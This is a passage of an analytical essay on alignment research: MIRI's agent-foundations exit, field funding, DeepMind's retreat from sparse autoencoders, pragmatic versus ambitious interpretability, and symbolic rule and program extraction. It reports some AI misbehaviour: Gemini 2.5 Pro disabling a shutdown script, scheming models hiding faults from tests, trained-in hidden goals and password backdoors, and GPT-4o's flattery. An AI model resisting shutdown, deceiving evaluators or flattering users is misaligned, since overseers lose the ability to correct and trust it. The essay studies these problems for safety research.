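MIRI's agent foundations team left the organization in June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". By December, MIRI (2024) had extended this judgement to the whole field, writing that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

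The 2017 programme therefore ended because its research stalled, while MIRI ended its support for agent foundations mainly because timelines had shortened. Language models contributed to the second decision because their capabilities shortened timelines, not because they showed that the theory was wrong.

One commenter on the newsletter, MIRI (2024), was puzzled by the second decision and asked why an institute that wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. MIRI had considered hosting the team as an independent group with its own restricted funding, which would have kept it together at modest cost, but did not explain why it rejected the idea. The objection is a good one, because the world would need people who still knew the subject if the pause campaign succeeded, even though the theory would probably come too late to matter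 if it failed.

### Where the mathematicians went

At the least, the team lost time to the closure. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported losing much of the first half of the year to the decision, and then to applying for grants and jobs. More than a month after the team closed, Demski had no grant and was asking for monthly donations online, but planned to continue much the same research, on when an AI will preserve safety-relevant properties as it modifies itself. Demski also thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed the work by depriving it of feedback.

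Others had moved earlier. Evan Hubinger was already writing about prosaic alignment at MIRI in 2020 and later joined Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris went to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm. Christiano moved in the opposite direction, leaving OpenAI in 2021 to found a small centre for theoretical alignment research.

The mathematical work has survived MIRI's withdrawal. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* described a March conference, planned for about 35 people, on topics including decision theory and logical induction. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at a broader conference on mathematical alignment that August. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee giving a personal view called the original team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions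 of agency.

AI progress made MIRI give up on theory, but it has given some other researchers a reason to return to it. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and others founded Sequent, a non-profit that wants principled reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it. Language models can now do research mathematics, and the founders think proofs can help people decide which lines of automated research to follow. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

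Sequent concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models still lack the judgement of the best researchers. Choosing definitions is close to what MIRI called deconfusion, so faster proofs may not remove the obstacle MIRI met. Sequent also expects to apply some ideas from agent foundations to existing language models, which would bring part of the old agenda into prosaic alignment.

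### How the field divides its people and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, with another 500 people in policy, advocacy and similar work. It places each organisation in one category. Adding up the active technical organisations gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time staff, 2025 |
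|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Language-model safety | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Other categories combined | 41 |

The totals for the large categories are unreliable. The list counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, and moving them to language-model safety would swap the totals of those two categories. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The list also omits independent researchers, such as Demski, and many academics.

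Still, agent foundations would remain tiny after any plausible correction. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify the papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It labelled 2,328 as AI safety, of which 657 were on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and 27 on agent foundations. Agent foundations therefore accounts for about 1% of both the staff and the papers, although conferences are a poor measure of this subject because its researchers often publish on internet forums.

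In the same count, safety grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with that year's last conference still to come. Much of the growth came from people outside the older alignment organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, but by 2026 only about one in six did. The newcomers mostly had experience with neural networks, so the field could shift towards language models without many theorists changing their minds.

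Training programmes probably reinforce this. MATS, which pairs trainees with established researchers, led 48 of the papers, slightly more than Google DeepMind. When an agenda has many mentors, they can train more successors than a handful of independent researchers with few places to offer.

There is no comparable breakdown of funding by agenda. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* comes closest to covering every agenda, but its compilers are not specialists in most of them and spent only about two hours on each entry. Individual announcements give some idea of the amounts. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to one research organisation in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10m, with several partners, for work on how large numbers of AI systems interact. Sequent is seeking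 $100m to $150m, which would change the funding of theory considerably if raised.

A single funder also has unusual influence. The conference papers credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, 120 times, and credit no other philanthropic funder more than ten times. Open Philanthropy's judgement of an agenda may therefore matter more than any benchmark, at least for researchers outside companies and governments.

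### Has the field given up on understanding?

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the field has lost ambition as well as a few theorists. In late 2025, after DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up full reverse-engineering of neural networks for more practical goals, Ngo wrote that large parts of the field were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". He exempted that team from his harshest criticism. He mainly criticized researchers who look only for small reductions in risk and choose projects by asking what will have an effect within ten years. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories.

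Ngo traced the problem to AI research as a whole. Early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, but with deep learning the field put that aim on hold "to optimize for more legible metrics". He admitted that it is easy to make such a story fit the past, and proposed checking whether people had resisted deep learning because it failed to explain thought. The turn to deep search in computer chess gives his account some support.

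Rohin Shah, who leads alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that some people believe small steps can reduce the risk substantially, and that the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" happens this way. Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could still greatly reduce risk. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worried them.

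Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, as are the famous comebacks of neglected methods. MIRI is a more relevant case, because it pursued deep understanding for about a decade and its own leaders judged that results came too slowly. Shah's argument has a different weakness, because incremental progress works best when people can see their mistakes and try again, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is less dependable if a future system can hide its faults during testing, or if the first serious failure is too large to correct. How much alignment research should aim at deep understanding therefore depends mainly on how many chances people expect to have to correct their mistakes.

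## Why did DeepMind's interpretability team step back from sparse autoencoders?

Ngo was responding to a change of plan by a DeepMind team that had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025, after linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, the team cut its research on improving SAEs, though it later published a large new collection of them for other researchers.

### How SAEs and linear probes work

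A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the activation for each token at each layer is a list of 2,304 numbers. People can't easily read concepts from this list because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers, and can therefore store more concepts than the list has numbers.

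Two numbers can hold three concepts, for example, if the concepts have the directions

$$(1,\ 0),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The first number is −½ for both the second and third concepts, so you can't distinguish them by that number alone. The two numbers together identify the active concept, as long as there is only one. Superposition therefore requires most concepts to be absent most of the time, which is plausible. Few sentences mention DNA, for example.

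An SAE is a small network that tries to find these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

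Here $f$ sets negative values to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 features, with only about 160 active for any one token.

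The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a feature has a true strength of $a$ and its direction doesn't overlap with any other. If the SAE records its strength as $z$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the SAE records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1. Newer designs are meant to avoid this. TopK, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

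A linear probe is much simpler. Someone collects examples with and without a property, such as harmful intent, and training finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

is high for the harmful examples and low for the others. A probe on Gemma 2 2B has 2,305 adjustable numbers, whereas the SAE above has about 340 million. But whoever trains a probe has to know what to look for. An SAE learns without labels, so it could in principle reveal a concept nobody had thought of, including one involved in deceiving people.

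Early results were encouraging. SAEs trained on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and by 2024 researchers had scaled them to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The most ambitious hope was that SAE features were the concepts the model used, so that people could eventually read its reasoning directly. Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check this against, so researchers mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's work, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

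### A test that SAEs were supposed to win

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests because they wanted a task that mattered to people with no interest in interpretability. They expected an ordinary linear probe, called dense because it uses the whole activation, to do better on data like its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

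The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others harmless by changing the instruction, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 examples tested the probes on out-of-distribution data. They came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and harmless instructions, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting violent words or a jailbreak from the training data.

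Each score in the table is an AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Probe, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | Above 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Too weak to fit the training set | Below the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
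| Dense probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The probe in the bottom row could use every SAE feature, so a bad choice of features can't explain its lower score. The SAE had lost information that the ordinary probe was using.

To test SAEs fairly, the team fine-tuned its existing ones on real chatbot conversations, which had been missing from their training data. This closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on conversations from scratch worked no better.

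The test still had weaknesses. The baseline scored above 0.999, so SAEs could at best have tied it. SAEs also helped improve the dense probe they were compared against. In an early version, one of the best SAE features for separating the two datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. If the team hadn't corrected this before training the final probes, the dense probe might have learned the same useless pattern.

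Smith and colleagues were not sure why SAEs had lost, but they suspected a mix of two causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may also have missed or blurred concepts that better training would recover.

### Other tests of detection and steering

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods, then scored it on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. When data were plentiful, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. At least some of those probes must have looked better on the validation data than they really were.

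Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs in conditions that ought to favour them, including very few examples, very uneven classes and wrong labels, but found no consistent benefit. On eight datasets with altered test data, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and the researchers changed the language of the test sentences. The SAE probe used eight features, one of which responded to scientific experiments. It did better with only the living-room feature, so it had picked up accidental patterns, which sparsity was meant to prevent.

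Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Both researchers had invested heavily in SAEs, which makes bias against SAEs less likely. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse when its researchers took each feature's highest value across a whole prompt. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not reliably beat ordinary probes that also combined information from several tokens.

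SAEs did no better at steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Smith and colleagues cited negative results from AxBench, a steering benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5, while a similar method that used SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods altered different layers of the model, so the use of SAE features may not explain the whole gap.

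### What the team decided

DeepMind's team announced that it was stepping back from fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour. They advised researchers who continued working on SAEs to focus less on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on finding out why SAEs failed at practical tasks. They could imagine returning to SAEs if somebody made significant progress on the core problems.

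The team's own result would not have been enough, but the shortage of successes elsewhere also influenced them. They argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find a convincing case where SAEs beat a baseline. This inference is reasonable if people had looked in the right places, but most of the tests concerned concepts that the researchers had already chosen. SAEs were supposed to be best at finding unexpected concepts, which is much harder to score.

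### Do SAEs find a model's own concepts?

Korznikov and colleagues tested the original hope more directly, a year after the decision. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The table shows the share of true directions each design recovered.

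| SAE design | All directions equally common | Some directions much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three weaker designs still reproduced about 70% of the variation in the activations. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and SAE researchers had spent much of 2024 improving that score. TopK's success in the easy case suggests that the problem comes partly from the SAE's design.

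Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs on real models with versions whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored close to the trained ones on three measures: how well descriptions of features predicted when they would be active (0.87 for the restricted SAEs against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

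These near-ties sound worse for SAEs than they are. "Barely" means that each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so up to 36% of its squared length could change. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that one design could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and scores for editing facts fell from a little over 0.7 to about 0.6. Training does improve SAEs, though it hardly changes their scores on several standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues call their study a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

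*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also supports the complaint about the tests. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks, and found that two of its measures could get worse as an SAE trained. He concluded that nobody should use those two. He also trained four similar SAEs from three random starting points each. On many of the measures, a different SAE scored best from each starting point. Years of small improvements to SAE design may therefore include a good deal of noise. The most reliable measure was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

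*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives the best recent reason for optimism about SAEs. Its theory predicts that SAEs find the most common features first and that larger SAEs add rarer ones, so many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. The study found this stability in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, although other researchers had reported that features tended to split as SAEs grew.

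This fits Korznikov and colleagues' result surprisingly well, since their SAEs also recovered mainly the most common directions. They considered the missing features a failure, but under the new theory those features are a reason to build larger SAEs. Lakatos expected a progressive research programme to make successful predictions of this kind. But the study used two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Stable features could still be useless for detecting deception in a chatbot.

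### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Joshua Engels and six colleagues turned the lesson they had drawn from SAEs into a general policy. They replaced the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks with that of solving specific problems on the way to safe AGI.

Under this policy, researchers start from a safety goal, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested, and choose a proxy task for it. Success on the task should make them more confident that they are getting closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error was a bad proxy by this standard, because nobody knew how much error would be acceptable or what a given reduction would make possible.

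Under the policy, researchers should also try the easiest methods first. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it had confused two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

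Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but only for a limited time. Nanda described an "aggressive" target of two weeks, after which they should either find an objective task that confirms they have learned something or move on. The team accepts that some work, such as developing new architectures, needs longer.

A two-week limit is very short compared with the decades that neural networks needed, but it applies only to a line of exploration within one team, and the same researchers can try another approach to the problem. The limit would do more harm if funders applied it to whole agendas.

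Simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may also stop working. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, written reasoning will reveal less, and tools that examine activations will become more valuable.

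### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older ambition in a reply to the DeepMind team. Gao compared testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing occasional messages, which give small and sometimes misleading clues. With a debugger, the programmer can see what is happening and notice wrong assumptions. This would matter most if a model were scheming, since a scheming model and an honest one might behave identically. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so an explanation of why a method works should remain useful longer than the method itself.

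Gao disputed the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can already write tests of understanding that every existing technique fails completely, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is progress, but the comparison is uneven because the team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

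One objection to Gao's goal is that a capable model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. Gao might accept a weaker goal, that a person could answer any particular question about the model given enough time. But a complete answer would still have to rule out hidden mechanisms elsewhere in the model. Approximate answers are more realistic, but an ambitious approach that accepts them looks quite similar to the pragmatic one.

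Jacob Steinhardt proposed a compromise in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. Researchers would train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting its behaviour from its activations. In one version, an encoder compresses each activation into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder must answer questions using only that list, which people can also read. Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not the features are the model's true concepts. On this view, an SAE that failed Korznikov and colleagues' test could still be useful.

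Another critic thinks the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of both alternatives, because researchers who study activations need expensive tools and extra work but still have to beat baselines that need neither. The critic expects the projects that survive to be those that improved a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

An edit to a model can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an edit to a model's activations changed its answer as intended, but through a pathway that the unedited model did not use. The DeepMind team's written policy accounts for this by allowing a proxy task to be a prediction about how the model works, which an experiment then tests. In practice, a manager choosing between projects may find it easier to reward the higher score.

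### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know what they would find. Nanda called them "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but said that simpler methods worked better once people knew which concept they wanted. SAEs helped show, for example, that language models internally represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE feature that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as well as the labels in a well-known dataset, because so many of the labels were wrong. However, they could reproduce such discoveries with simpler methods once they had worked out how.

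Auditing games test whether players can discover a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model. SAEs were among the tools that succeeded in an early game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Such games are a fairer test of SAEs than detecting harmful intent, because nobody can train a probe for a goal they haven't guessed. But the players also had data that included some of the documents used to plant the goal, so a good search of those documents could account for much of their success. The builders of a real deceptive model might have no such documents to search.

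*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a newer tool in which one language model is trained to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. It resembles an SAE, with text in place of the list of features. In an automated auditing game, AI agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. The descriptions can be wrong, because the first model may make plausible guesses about things the activation does not contain.

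Subhash Kantamneni, who led the earlier comparison on 113 datasets and has since moved to Anthropic, is one of this study's lead authors. At least one prominent critic of SAEs therefore kept the goal of finding unexpected concepts but switched to a different tool.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) warned against dismissing whole fields, having seen neural networks go from a supposed dead end to the centre of AI. But Potts could not point to a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. People noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery from the model's behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, OpenAI fixed it without studying the model's internals. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, a month after Potts's paper, gave a better example, though simple differences between prompts worked just as well as SAE features.

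### Was the decision premature?

The decision looks justified for DeepMind's team based only on the evidence available in 2025, which excludes the random baselines and the new theory of features.

SAEs lost even though the team included some of the leading experts on them, tried several ways of training them and gave them far more computing than the probes needed. This is the opposite of the usual problem, in which a new method wins because researchers neglected the baseline. The task was a fair test of SAEs as detectors, because the team had predicted that they would do well on unfamiliar data, but it was a poor test of their value for discovery, and the team limited its conclusion accordingly.

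Nobody could tell in 2025 whether the flaws in SAEs were fundamental. The team could easily restart the work if they weren't, since its earlier SAEs were public and other groups were still working on the problems, so the uncertainty was a weaker reason to continue than it would normally be. Korznikov and colleagues later trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. But SAEs for the largest models cost far more, and only the companies that own those models can train them.

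Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. The DeepMind team thinks AGI may arrive soon, so it sees little value in a tool that might work in ten years. Some supporters of the ambitious approach answer that research should be judged by its promise over a decade of work, much of it done by AI. The results on harmful intent are consistent with both positions.

### SAE research in 2026

Most of the field did not follow DeepMind's team in stepping back from SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, many of them from 2026, on subjects including search, medical text and the removal of dangerous knowledge. They recommend SAEs for exploring many questions with one set of features, and a well-tuned probe for detecting something already known. The DeepMind team had reached a similar conclusion the year before.

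DeepMind's team had stopped trying to improve SAEs, but it helped keep research on them going by supplying much of the field's tooling. In December 2025 it released SAEs and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a "surge" of research using SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority.

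A more serious challenge to SAEs came from outside the benchmarks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons could be interpreted in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that shaped early thinking on the subject. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design problems and weak tools. After design changes that kept the model's size and training data the same, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also sparse and predictable enough to describe briefly.

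If this holds up, SAEs address a problem that mostly does not exist, and researchers could study the original network directly. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

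Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to popularise SAEs, announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Unlike DeepMind's team, which changed course after its method lost to a simpler one, Anthropic's was responding mainly to what its models could now do. Lindsey points to models that reveal less of their reasoning in writing, and to recent cases of serious misbehaviour that somebody had to investigate.

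## Has symbolic interpretability been fairly tested?

A good sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features in a model, but people still have to work out what the model does with them. Symbolic interpretability explains a network with rules, formulas or programs that a person can read and a machine can run, so anyone can compare the outputs of these explanations with the network's on new inputs.

Symbolic interpretability covers several projects. Rule extraction looks for if-then rules that give the same answers as a network, whether or not the network works that way. Program recovery tries to find the procedure that a small network has learned. Some researchers fit formulas or programs to single components of a larger model. Others build neurosymbolic models, which are partly symbolic by design. These projects share few methods or tests, so a failure in one is weak evidence against the others.

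### Rules that imitate a network

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, according to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026). Some later methods worked backwards through the network one layer at a time. They replaced each condition in a rule with new rules about the layer below, then combined the replacements in every possible way. A rule with five conditions, each with ten replacements, would become 100,000 rules after one layer.

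*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this explosion. It first records the network's answer to each training example. For each hidden layer, a standard decision-tree program then finds rules that predict those answers from the layer's activations, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.5 and unit 7 is below 0.2, answer A". ECLAIRE runs the tree program again to predict, from the original inputs, whether the whole "if" part of each rule is true for a given example. Finally, it pools the rules from all the layers and combines their predictions by voting.

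The table compares ECLAIRE with a simpler method that ignores the network's interior and fits a tree directly to its answers. Agreement is the share of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer.

| Task | Units in each hidden layer | ECLAIRE: agreement | ECLAIRE: rules | Simple tree: agreement | Simple tree: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial "exclusive or" data | 64, 32, 16 | 91.4% | 87 | 53% | 1 |
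| Breast cancer, first task | 128, 16 | 94.7% | 48 | 93% | 22 |
| Breast cancer, second task | 128, 16 | 89.4% | 30 | 89.3% | 13 |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 64, 32, 16 | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Particle detection | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| 26 letters of the alphabet | 128, 64 | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

Looking inside the network helped a lot on the artificial task, where only two of the ten inputs matter and neither is informative alone. Even there, ECLAIRE used 87 rules for a pattern that four can describe. On the other tasks it gained at most two points, with many more rules, and on the letters it did worse than the simple tree. High accuracy can also be misleading. In the second cancer task, ECLAIRE's rules were right 88.9% of the time, but a program that always named the most common type would be right 91.3% of the time.

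### Why agreement is not enough

Rule-extraction researchers usually call this agreement "fidelity". Faithfulness is a stricter standard because it measures how well an explanation describes the network's computation, not just its outputs.

Suppose that researchers give 100,000 inputs to a network and to the rules extracted from it, and the two agree on 99% of them. If 50 of the inputs trigger dangerous behaviour, all 50 could be among the 1,000 on which the network and the rules disagree. This is far more likely than it would be if the disagreements were random, because a method that rewards short rules and high agreement will tend to drop rare exceptions. Ignoring all 50 makes the rules shorter and lowers agreement by only 0.05 percentage points.

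Perfect agreement would not be enough either. Suppose the network behaves dangerously when a message contains a certain password, and the test messages with the password happen to be the only ones in French. A rule that flags French messages would match the network on all 100,000 inputs but miss any English message that contains the password.

Real methods make both kinds of mistake. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "fidelity" in the literature often means agreement with the training data, not with the network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular tool for tracing a model's computation. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the tool could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour.

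### Recovering the program in a small network

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover whole programs automatically. Their method, MIPS, came from MIT physicist Max Tegmark's group and works on recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state (a short list of numbers) from each step to the next.

MIPS trains networks of different sizes to find the smallest one that does the task perfectly, then rewrites its weights in a simpler equivalent form. Next it looks for whole numbers encoded in the network's state. For example, if part of the state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the network is probably storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. After decoding the states, MIPS tabulates the next state for each combination of state and input, searches for the simplest formulas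 that fit the table, and puts them into a Python loop.

When a network had learned to add two binary numbers, its states fell into four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits. If $c$ and $d$ are the next digits of the two numbers and $b$ is the amount carried, the recovered program computes

$$y=b\oplus c\oplus d,\qquad b'=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b+c+d>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

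As in ordinary column addition, the output digit $y$ is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the new carry $b'$ is 1 if at least two are. The team then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly. The proof is about the program, so it applies to the network only where the two match.

MIPS recovered a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. The networks were tiny, with hidden states that needed at most 81 numbers, and only one number for 16 of the tasks. The team had already dropped any task that its networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures were failures to extract a program. Some happened because the network stored information in continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, as it did when finding the most frequent digit in a list.

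GPT-4 Turbo, working directly from examples, solved 30 of the 62 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-item lists and had three attempts, while MIPS trained its networks on thousands of examples at a time. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, and presented the two approaches as complementary. Today's language models would probably solve many more of the tasks, but that wouldn't make them a substitute for MIPS as an interpretability method. A language model can write a correct addition program from examples without showing how a particular network adds.

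In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered RASP programs from small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's. The method translates the network's weights directly into a program, then removes or simplifies every part that makes little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the direct translation would have 16,201,616 lines. The final program had three lines, which count the characters and pick the most common one.

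Huang and colleagues trained the networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. They counted a recovered program as a success if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. Where a network could handle the longer inputs, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on nine of 14 artificial languages. It failed on all six tasks where the network couldn't handle them. The researchers suspect that those networks contain many entangled rules of thumb rather than a simple program.

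These programs come from the network's weights, so they are better evidence of how it works than rules fitted to its answers. But a program could meet a 90% threshold and still fail on all 50 dangerous inputs.

### OpenAI's sparse circuits

Another way to get readable mechanisms is to train a network that has them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

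The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) carries the type of mark to the end of the string. A programmer could write the same algorithm in a few lines of code, but the circuit is a diagram of weights.

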